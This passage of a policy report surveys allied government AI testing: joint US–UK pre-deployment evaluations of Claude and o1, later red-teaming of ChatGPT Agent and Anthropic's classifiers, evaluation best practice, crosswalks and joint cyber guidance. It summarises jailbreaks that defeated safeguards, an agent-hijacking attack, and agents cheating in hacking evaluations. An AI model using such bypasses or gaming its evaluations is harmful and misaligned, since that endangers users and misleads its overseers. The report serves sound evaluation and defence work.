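| Hacking, American set | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, British non-expert tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, British apprentice tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
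| Improving a machine-learning model, American | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, British | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, British | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

For the machine-learning tasks, the American institute put each result on a common scale:

score = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (best human result − baseline)

If the starting program classifies 50% of images correctly, the best human entry 90% and the agent's version 70%, the agent scores 50%, because its version is halfway between the other two. The testers gave a zero to any version that did worse than the starting program.

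Many of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much. On the American hacking set, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which estimates how much a score might have changed if the testers had picked other challenges of the same kind. For the Claude test, they calculated it by dividing the spread of scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. A score of 35% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about 7.6 points.

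The evidence that o1 was better at these challenges is stronger than the error bars suggest, because it solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three that none of them did. All three involved cryptography, so its advantage may have been narrow.

The British apprentice tasks show how unsafe it is to compare scores from different reports. The upgraded Claude scored 36% in the November report, the same as o1 in the December report, but Claude scored 46% when the institute ran both models for December. The set had shrunk from 14 tasks to 13, and with so few tasks each success adds nearly eight points. The December report is also inconsistent about o1's score, giving 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. The official web summary gives 36%.

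In biology, the American institute compared the models with PhD-level experts. Claude was clearly worse than the experts at planning the cloning of DNA, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading figures. It was about as good as they were at reading tables and, with software tools, slightly better at working with DNA and protein sequences. The questions covered ordinary research and did not test whether the model could help with weapons, or whether someone using it could carry out the work in a laboratory.

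The safeguard results were the clearest in either report. The British institute reused, unchanged, an attack it had developed against the older Claude. Under this attack, the new model complied with 78% of harmful HarmBench requests at the first attempt and 98% within five. To check whether the attack made the model less capable, the institute gave it hard science questions with and without the attack, and its accuracy hardly changed. The American testers used variants of public jailbreaks and also got past the safeguards in most cases. The main benefit of having more than one institute test a model is that teams with different methods can confirm each other's findings, as these two did.

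### Deciding what to publish

The institutes gave the companies their initial findings before release but published their reports afterward. The Claude report came out on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model, and the o1 report on 18 December, 13 days after the model.

Each institute could withhold its own results. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and their later *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both state that the British institute withheld its biology findings, so readers got only the American results in the risk area where a shared view might matter most. The o1 evaluation also says that the American institute had help from hacking specialists at the NSA and CISA and from biologists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

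Neither report concluded that a model was safe or unsafe to release, and both warned readers not to interpret the results that way. The institutes had spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost, so an attacker with more money might get better results from the model. The British institute also said it could not determine the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. This caution was reasonable after such short tests, but it left the decision about release entirely to the companies.

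### Finding and fixing flaws in 2025

In 2025 the two institutes spent more of their time looking for security flaws that the companies could fix. They sometimes tested different things. At OpenAI, CAISI examined whether an outsider could take over ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf, while UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI had early access to the agent and attacked it after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new weaknesses that at first seemed useless to attackers. Combining these with a method of hijacking the AI itself produced an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that knew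 only conventional security might well have stopped after finding the two weaknesses and reported no serious danger.

The British work started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led the company to change the product, while others led it to retrain its filters or enforce its policies differently.

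By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked on a wide range of requests, and they set off many warnings. An ordinary user would probably have been banned for this, but the testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off the system that bans users.

At Anthropic, both institutes tested the same defence, a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, under separate agreements. They found that the filters could be beaten by hidden instructions, disguised harmful requests, and attacks that a computer program improved automatically. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched individual flaws and, after one especially broad attack, restructured the safeguards. It had given the testers several early versions of the filters so they could find some flaws before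 the filters reached customers.

These projects did more than the 2024 tests to make particular products safer, but they are harder for outsiders to assess. The companies published the accounts themselves and gave few numbers. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mainly refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST did the same, and added that CAISI had worked in partnership with the British. Both companies had an interest in describing flaws they had already fixed. Their lists probably include most of the serious flaws, but outsiders can't tell how many remained.

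### Joint work since then

The institutes have also worked together on public competitions, which produce a far wider variety of attacks on AI systems than a small team of officials could think of. In April 2025 the American institute became a co-judge of a British-run contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules, according to Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company involved in the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents a later paper by the two institutes, Gray Swan and several developers on the data from a large contest of this kind.

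In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The company released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment came out about a week after the release, before the weights were available, so defenders had a few days' notice of what attackers would soon be able to run on their own machines.

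One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. The testers made the network vulnerable on purpose and gave Kimi K3 a way in, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. Nobody was defending the network, so a real one would be harder to attack. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of them, according to The Decoder.

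Kimi K3 was easier to test jointly because anyone could use it and the results did not embarrass an American or British company. Testing it also fit CAISI's instructions to assess adversaries' systems. The test is good evidence that the two teams could still work together quickly in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that they could still share an unreleased American model.

### The International Network

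The wider group of institutes grew out of the statement of intent that accompanied the Seoul Declaration. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In late 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI presented the change as a sign of the members' commitment to rigorous evidence. The new name dropped the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. The name suits the Network's testing exercises, which always focused more on how to measure models than on whether particular models were safe.

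In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. One covered school mathematics, one reading comprehension, and one general knowledge in 14 languages. They knew the first two had become too easy to separate good models from better ones, but NIST explained that they wanted to learn about the process of testing together. Their experts met weekly to coordinate the work. On the general knowledge benchmark, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

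The February 2025 exercise had a language part, led by Singapore with help from Japan, and a hacking part, led by Britain. In the language part, testers gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The ten languages included Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. Sometimes a model added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, which a careless grader could easily score as a refusal.

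In July 2025 the Network published its exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on hacking. Members also varied the method. South Korea changed the model's size and how random its answers were, France gave the automated grader different instructions, and Australia added its own measures.

Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise when they checked in October 2026. The Network has continued to meet, including in Seoul in July 2026, and now focuses more on agreeing on good practice.

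### How much the method changes the result

The choice of grader made a large difference in the Network's exercises. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers usually have another AI model score them and then check a sample themselves. In the language exercise, the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 15% for Telugu and almost 19% for Japanese. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the grading model. Adan and colleagues report that it was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

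A grader that is wrong that often can make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. A country whose language the grader handles badly would have good reason to distrust the results, even if the test worked well in English. For comparison, when British staff checked the automated scores in the 2024 safeguard tests, they agreed with the grader more than 90% of the time, and usually more than 95%.

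The 2024 reports also show the effect of other choices:

- **Tools.** Claude got much better at questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could run software, but tools had no clear effect on the questions about cloning.
- **Format.** On most of the sequence questions that the American institute rewrote, o1 did worse when it had to write an answer than when it could choose from a list. Some of its wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 in place of 379.
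- **Repetition.** When the testers took o1's most common answer from 20 attempts at each cloning question, it matched the human experts. Its ordinary score appeared to be lower than theirs.
- **Budget.** Cutting the limit on the American hacking challenges from 100 messages to 50 hardly affected Claude. Cutting it to 15 hurt every model.

On the American machine-learning tasks, the upgraded Claude averaged 57% in the first report. In the second, it was one of the comparison models, none of which averaged more than 49%. Between the two reports, the institute had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100. The drop is about as large as the standard error, so it may be partly or entirely due to chance. But a government with a 50% threshold would have found the same model above it in the first report and below it in the second, within a month.

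Later British work suggests that these problems grew as models improved. In summer 2026, UK AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured abilities and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. It also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. An agent that takes a shortcut to the flag may get full marks without the skill the testers meant to measure. Even if two institutes use identical tasks, they therefore need to agree on computing budgets and on what counts as cheating before they can compare scores.

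### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues used the reports of the three Network exercises to record whether each member had helped design the test and whether it had run any models. The ten members have 29 records rather than 30 because the United States took no part in the third exercise. The pilot report names only the three members that led the exercise, so seven records contain no known role.

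| Institute | Pilot | Languages and hacking | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Comments only | Absent |
| Japan | Not known | Led, ran models | Language work and analysis |
| Australia | Not known | Designed new parts, ran models | Designed new parts, ran models |
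| France | Not known | Designed new parts | Designed new parts, ran models |
| South Korea | Not known | Language work and analysis | Designed new parts, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not known | Comments only | Ran models |
| Canada | Not known | Language work and analysis | Language work and analysis |
| Kenya | Not known | Language work and analysis | Designed new parts |

Singapore and Britain led parts of every exercise, ran the main tests and supplied much of the method. Other members more often translated prompts, checked answers in their own languages and helped interpret the results. That work is essential, since a British tester can't judge an answer in Kiswahili, but it gives those members little control over which risks the exercise covers.

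In the second exercise, Kenya checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya gained influence over the content but not the means to repeat the test. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead.

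Lack of money does not fully explain why some members have no record of running models, because Canada has none either. Canada may have preferred to specialise in languages and analysis. The researchers relied on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and they caution that a member with no recorded role may still have contributed. For a small institute, contributing translations and letting Singapore pay for the computing could be sensible. It becomes a problem if Singapore stops offering, or if the institute wants to test something the leaders consider unimportant.

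The United States took a smaller part in each exercise. It helped to lead the pilot, contributed only comments on the hacking analysis in the second, and was absent from the third. The documents give no reason. The third exercise came out in July 2025, a month after the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it new instructions, so a change of priorities is a plausible reason. That same month CAISI was testing ChatGPT Agent in what it described as a partnership with the British, so the United States had not withdrawn from all work with allies. CAISI seems to have preferred close work with one capable partner and the American companies to exercises with the whole group.

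### Inspect, Moonshot and the question of dependence

Much of this work runs on software from Britain or Singapore. The British institute made its Inspect software public in April 2024. It handles the routine parts of a test: sending prompts, giving the model tools, running the loop in which the model uses them, and scoring the answers. Singapore's equivalent is Moonshot, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.

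The American institute used Inspect, the British framework, in both of the 2024 tests. It rebuilt the public hacking challenges and the machine-learning tasks to work with Inspect, and fixed some faults in them. American staff chose their own tasks, wrote instructions, set limits and interpreted the results. The "joint" tests could be described as the Americans adopting a British tool, but using it did not force them to accept British judgements about what was dangerous.

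The British institute also borrowed tests, adapting just over half of its software and reasoning tasks from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The American institute's set of hacking tasks came from researchers at Stanford. Few people can write good tests, so an institute that wrote all its own would get less done, and the work would probably be worse.

Shared software makes joint work easier because an institute can send its partner a test that will run without weeks of adaptation. Inspect is open source, so the partner can also read the code, change it and keep using it if relations between the governments worsen. The British institute has since released more tools, including programs for analysing what agents did and for isolating them while they work. The main drawback, which Thurnherr described, is that a shared fault could mislead several institutes at once.

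Moonshot created a different kind of dependence in the Network's exercises, because Singapore ran most of the language tests itself and passed the outputs to other members to work on. The American institute could have repeated its Inspect tests without asking the UK, but Kenya, as far as the published records show, could not rerun its own fraud tasks without Singapore. Who wrote the software therefore matters less than who has access to the model, a computer to run it on and the right to publish the results.

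In the February 2025 exercise, Japan and Australia ran their own tests alongside Singapore's, with Australia testing in Mandarin. Institutes could go further by routinely having a second member rerun a sample of every joint test on its own machines, with its own grader. This would require little beyond computing and staff time for a publicly available model, but both institutes would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

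## Shared evaluation standards and security guidance

A joint test occupies a few specialists for a few weeks. To influence the far larger number of companies that build, buy and test AI, allied governments use two methods that need no treaty: compatible frameworks, which let a company reuse work it did for one country in another, and security advice published jointly by their cyber agencies.

### Crosswalks between national frameworks

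A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, so a company that already follows the first can see how much of the second it has covered. NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published one in October 2023. It was the first that either government had completed with another, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI).

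NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify are both voluntary. The NIST framework, released in January 2023, sets out results that an organisation should aim for, under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. AI Verify is a checklist for a particular AI system, with software for testing it, and does not give companies a pass or fail. For each item on the checklist, IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives the desired outcome, the steps to take and the evidence to keep.

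One of the American outcomes, GOVERN 6, is that an organisation has policies for the risks and benefits of software and data from other companies. NIST (2023) matched it to items under five of AI Verify's 11 principles. The table below takes each item's content from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024). The last column uses the example of a bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a supplier.

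| AI Verify item | What the company should do | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1.2 | Publish a privacy policy, which could disclose the role of third parties | Tell applicants that an outside firm handles their data |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | Assess the vendor's claim about accuracy | Try the model on its own past loans |
| Safety 4.4 and 4.5 | Consider how the system might fail, and plan for it | Keep staff ready to assess applications by hand |
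| Data governance 8.1 to 8.4 | Check the data's quality, origin and legality, and the team's competence | Ask where the supplier got its training data |
| Accountability 9.5 | Assess whether a "black box" model suits the purpose | Avoid using a model built for consumers on small businesses |

A bank that has done all this has much of what it needs for GOVERN 6. It would still have to write a general policy on suppliers, because the AI Verify checks apply to one system at a time.

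The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that the two frameworks do not match one-to-one. One Singaporean item can count towards several American outcomes. The crosswalk also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, because the American framework has no testing software to compare. The crosswalk can therefore show that both governments want companies to check a model for bias, but not that they would accept the same result.

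Crosswalks also go out of date. IMDA has renumbered its checklist since the 2023 crosswalk, so a company that used that crosswalk with today's checklist would do the wrong check. Item 1.1.2 now concerns telling people that a product uses AI, and the privacy policy has moved to item 1.4.1.

The 2023 version of AI Verify did not cover generative AI, the kind that the institutes test. A second crosswalk, which NIST (2025) published in May, filled that gap and was much more detailed, covering more than 200 American actions instead of 19 broad outcomes. The work therefore continued after Trump returned to office. But NIST's public *Crosswalk Documents* page lists IMDA as the provider of the second crosswalk and NIST as the provider of the first, so the second is better evidence of Singapore's commitment than of Washington's.

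Japan's institute and NIST produced two crosswalks in 2024, one on terminology in April and one on concepts in September. South Korea's crosswalk covers 67 items from a guide by its Telecommunications Technology Association, according to NIST (2024).

### The EU-US Trade and Technology Council

In June 2021, the EU and the United States tried something more ambitious by setting up the Trade and Technology Council, where European commissioners and American cabinet members met to coordinate policy. *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council* (Belton and Gruenig, 2025) describes it as a signal that the Biden administration wanted to reaffirm the transatlantic relationship.

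The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) set up three expert groups and planned four main products:

- shared definitions of terms such as "risk" and "bias"
- a public online collection of metrics and methods for measuring whether AI is trustworthy
- a tracker of existing and emerging risks, using evidence from real incidents
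- compatible tests of AI risks.

The EU and the United States acknowledged that they might disagree about who should be legally responsible for assessing risks and which measures should be compulsory. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, while NIST's framework was voluntary. With common metrics, a company could at least have measured its system once and used the results under both regimes.

The EU and the United States started with definitions. Experts from both sides presented 65 terms in May 2023, invited comments that autumn and received 34 contributions. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* was published for the Council's April 2024 meeting. It added 13 terms and amended 24. The experts noted that nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms and took this as evidence of an emerging consensus.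 This is weak evidence, because people may also ignore definitions they don't expect to use.

Many of the entries are useful but uncontroversial, such as "data poisoning", which means tampering with training data so that a model learns something it should not. When the experts sorted the comments, they discarded those about terms that still had no fixed definition in laws or official documents. A shared definition might have helped most with those terms, because neither side yet had its own to defend.

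They took their definition of "AI system" from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act has a very similar one. The two sides therefore ended up describing the technology in nearly the same way, though probably more because of the OECD than the Council.

The Council has not met since April 2024. In March 2025, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) predicted that the Trump administration would probably ignore the Council rather than abolish it. PISM's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025) lists AI terminology among the Council's limited successes but does not mention the collection of metrics or the risk tracker. The European Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community!* now describes the format as "no longer active" and gives 30 September 2026 as the closing date for the Council's online forum.

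An election could disrupt the Council much more easily than the crosswalk with Singapore, because the Council depended on senior politicians from both sides continuing to meet. The crosswalk needed only two agencies to do some clerical work.

### The best practice that Britain promised for July 2026

In April 2026, Britain said it would use the institutes' next meeting, in July, to publish best practice on evaluating AI models, Reuters reported. The International Network completed the document in time for a meeting in Seoul, and the Australian government posted it on 24 July.

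The work had begun in San Diego in December 2025, at a meeting hosted by CAISI where Britain became the Network's coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that members agreed on. The principles include deciding in advance what a test is for and reporting methods fully enough for others to repeat it. Members could not settle some other questions, including what testers should keep secret and what they should drop when money is short.

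NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) turns part of this into instructions (NAAIMES is the Network's abbreviation). It is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. The main steps are:

1. Decide why you are testing and define exactly what you want to measure. "Good at science" is too vague, but "able to answer graduate-level science questions" can work.
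2. Choose existing tests that measure it. Avoid those that are too easy to separate the best models, and consider whether a model may have seen the answers in training.
3. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs at the level relevant to your purpose.
4. Try small runs first, then do the full run and keep complete records.
5. Read the records to look for errors, unintended refusals and cheating.

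For the third step, where its advice is most precise, the Network suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five for early experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, a tester might use 4, 146 and 50. Testers who adjust their prompts on the final-score questions may end up with prompts that work well only on those questions. The Network considers this one of the most common and most serious mistakes.

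This split makes the final score less precise. If a model answers half of the 50 final questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it reliably from a model that scored ten points higher. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says testers with many questions can keep a larger share for the final score.

The document also addresses some problems from the Network's joint exercises. It recommends that testers grade every model's answers the same way, even if they prompt each model differently to bring out its best performance. When an AI model does the grading, testers should compare a sample of its scores with human judgements. The Network sets no limit on how much disagreement is acceptable, though a newcomer would have good reason to want one, because automated graders often disagreed with people in the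 joint exercises.

More surprisingly, the July document gives no advice on how to test for differences between languages. One of the eight principles from San Diego was that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, and the Network had found large differences between languages in its own tests.

The Network also left out tests of AI agents, attempts to get around safeguards, studies of uplift and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. It didn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. Members chose automated tests of models because new evaluators will probably start there, and they plan to cover agents next. For now, the advice would be more useful to a consultancy comparing chatbots for a hospital than to an institute checking whether a new model can break into networks.

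UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes companion pieces that some members wrote on the questions left open in San Diego. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that would help people misuse a model or would spoil the test. France's institute advised testers with little money to ask first what decision the results will inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole application, since users rarely use a model on its own.

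The United States influenced the July document despite its shrinking role in the joint exercises. The Network built mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated testing. Before the document came out, CAISI (2026) noted that the San Diego consensus reflected many of its own efforts, and promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Writing the guidance that others adapt may advance those interests with fewer resources than running tests with nine partners.

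### How cyber agencies come to sign the same document

When cyber agencies issue joint advice, one or two of them lead the drafting, partners comment, and those that approve add their official seals to the published version. Officials call this "co-sealing". It signals endorsement but creates no legal duty. CISA issued over 90% of its 2024 cybersecurity advisories jointly with partners.

In April 2023, for example, CISA and several partners published advice for software makers on being "secure by design", which means building security into a product from the start so that customers do not have to add it later. They then collected feedback from companies, trade associations and participants in a focus group at the DEF CON hacking conference. In October 2023, CISA and 17 other American and foreign organisations published a revised version, which carried the seals of eight more foreign agencies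 than the first, according to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* (JCDC is CISA's programme for working with companies and other partners).

Publishing early and revising later gets the advice to companies sooner. It also lets an agency that needs longer to get approval at home join the second version without delaying the first.

### From the 2023 guidelines to the Five Eyes call of 2026

The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development apply the same principle. They were published on 27 November 2023, 25 days after the Bletchley summit ended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work and developed the text with CISA. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir among the organisations that contributed.

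Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the AI security guidelines, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The countries included every G7 member and some outside the usual circle of allies, such as Chile, Israel and Nigeria. The guidelines were written mainly for companies whose AI products use a model hosted by someone else. In an NCSC blog post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W also urged managers and data scientists to read them. The advice covers four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. It includes working out how someone might attack a system, checking suppliers and protecting the model.

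Agencies later wrote narrower guides, usually with fewer partners. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) was for organisations running AI systems that someone else had built. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) covered the data used to train and run models. In December 2025, agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as power stations and waterworks.

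The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a very different kind of text on 22 June 2026, two months after UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed it to boards and executives, and warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They called for five actions:

- Disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed to the internet.
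- Install security updates faster, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
- Deal with old systems that no longer get updates.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly.
- Rehearse the response to a breach before one happens.

They also encouraged organisations to use AI to defend themselves, for example by finding flaws earlier or spotting unusual network behaviour. The heads of the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies signed, along with two American officials, one from the NSA and one from CISA.

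| Date | Guidance | Countries | Audience | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | 18 countries | Providers of AI systems | Build in security at every stage |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Five Eyes | Organisations running AI built by others | Check models before use and control access to them |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand | Organisations that train or run AI | Verify where data came from and whether anyone has altered it |
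| December 2025 | Principles for AI in operational technology | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands | Operators of critical infrastructure | Keep people in control and plan for failures |
| June 2026 | Statement on the AI shift in cyber risk | Five Eyes | Boards and executives | Do the basics faster |

In July 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published advice on how companies should work with outside researchers who find security flaws in their products (Sivesind, 2026, *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*). The advice was not specifically about AI, but companies will need such arrangements more as AI makes flaws easier to find.

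The United States does not always involve its allies. In an advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American frontier models, that is, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. No foreign agency co-published the advisory. Allies may have had less reason to join because the complaint concerned the property of American companies, or Washington may not have asked them.

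### Speed, support and precision

| | Compatible frameworks | Joint security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six months from the EU-US roadmap to the first definitions; seven from the San Diego meeting to the Network's document | Six months between the two versions of the secure-by-design guide |
| Signatories | Two governments for a typical crosswalk; ten members for the Network's document | From six agencies for the June 2026 call to 23 for the 2023 guidelines |
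| Precision | High in places, such as item-by-item matches and proportions for dividing test questions | Broad actions, with no deadlines or targets in the June 2026 call |
| Evidence of use | Little for the EU-US definitions; too early to tell for the Network's document | A British code and a European technical specification built on the 2023 guidelines |

The two methods took about the same time in these cases, though a cyber agency can publish a short warning much faster. They differ more in precision. A crosswalk has to match particular requirements, so mistakes in it are easy to find. It is much harder to tell whether a company has followed the advice to "accelerate patching processes" when nobody has defined how fast patching should be.

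Vague wording probably helps attract signatories. Agencies in 18 countries could endorse secure design without changing their national rules. If the guidelines had set a deadline in days for companies to fix serious flaws, each agency would have had to check that deadline against its country's laws and the demands of its industries.

### Whether voluntary guidance changes anything

One objection to this advice is that companies can ignore it without penalty. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the 2023 guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held advice. In June 2026 the Five Eyes leaders wrote that their own five actions were "not new". Their repeated call to replace unsupported systems suggests that most organisations had not yet done so.

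That inference is reasonable, but it does not show that the guidance had no effect. Some companies may have acted on it while others did nothing, and new systems age. Measuring the effect would require comparing companies' practices before and after they read the guidance.

Other bodies can turn voluntary advice into firmer standards. In January 2025 Britain published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI that built on the 2023 guidelines, and in April 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification based on the code. A buyer can write such a specification into a contract much more easily than a general call for secure design.

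The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches Singapore's checklist to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Independent auditors can certify companies against that standard, so records kept for AI Verify could help a company get a certificate that its customers recognise.

Governments can also make familiar security advice compulsory for their own agencies. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 29*, Australian government agencies must test their AI systems for well-known vulnerabilities. Suppliers may have to meet this requirement to sell to the government. The joint guidelines may not have influenced the rule, since Australian officials could have written it without them.

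The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the nearest thing to an enforceable rule on model testing. NAAIMES notes that it requires companies that sign its safety chapter to show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. The Network's advice could help signatories do the tests properly, though the EU wrote this requirement a year before the advice appeared. Britain and Canada promised in October 2026 to develop compatible AI security standards, which might eventually be another way for the advice to enter formal rules.

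The evidence is therefore stronger for security guidance than for evaluation practice, but it shows only that a standards body adopted the advice, not that companies became harder to attack. Turning guidance into a formal standard is also slow. ETSI's specification came 17 months after the 2023 guidelines, while the Five Eyes leaders warned that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date within months. Formal standards are better suited to advice that changes slowly, such as checking where training data came from, than to judgements about what the newest models can do.

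## Rules for state behaviour in cyberspace among allies

Governments have also agreed on how they should behave in cyberspace. The main text is a list of 11 voluntary norms that experts from 20 governments drew up for the United Nations in 2015. The group included the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but also China and Russia. The General Assembly then called on every UN member to be guided by the experts' report.

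### The 11 norms

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) labels the norms (a) to (k). In plain words, states should:

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Work together to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | Consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible |
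| (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by cyber means |
| (d) | Cooperate against terrorists and criminals who use the internet |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| (f) | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly support others who do |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
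| (h) | Help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, if it asks, and act on requests to stop attacks coming from their territory |
| (i) | Take reasonable steps to keep technology supply chains trustworthy, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools |
| (j) | Encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share the remedies |
| (k) | Not attack another state's cyber emergency teams, or use their own teams to attack others |

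None of the norms mentions AI, and none prohibits spying. The norms that matter most for AI cover critical infrastructure, the use of a state's territory, help for states under attack, and the reporting of flaws. In 2021, the United Nations published more detailed guidance on all four from a later group of experts.

Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The guidance suggests health care, energy, water, finance and elections, among others. Norm (f) forbids activity that "intentionally damages" such infrastructure "or otherwise impairs" its use, and it is unclear whether impairment has to be intentional too. That could matter if a government sent an AI agent to map a foreign power grid and the agent shut part of it down by mistake, because the government could say that it had not intended any damage.

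Under the guidance, a state affected by activity that seems to come from another state's territory should notify that state. The notified state should acknowledge the message and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting that it is true. The notified state should also take reasonable steps to end any ongoing activity. It is not expected to monitor all activity on its networks, and the origin of an attack does not by itself make it responsible.

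A state that receives a request for help under norm (h) should offer what it reasonably can, but need not guarantee a result. Standard forms for making and answering these requests would save time.

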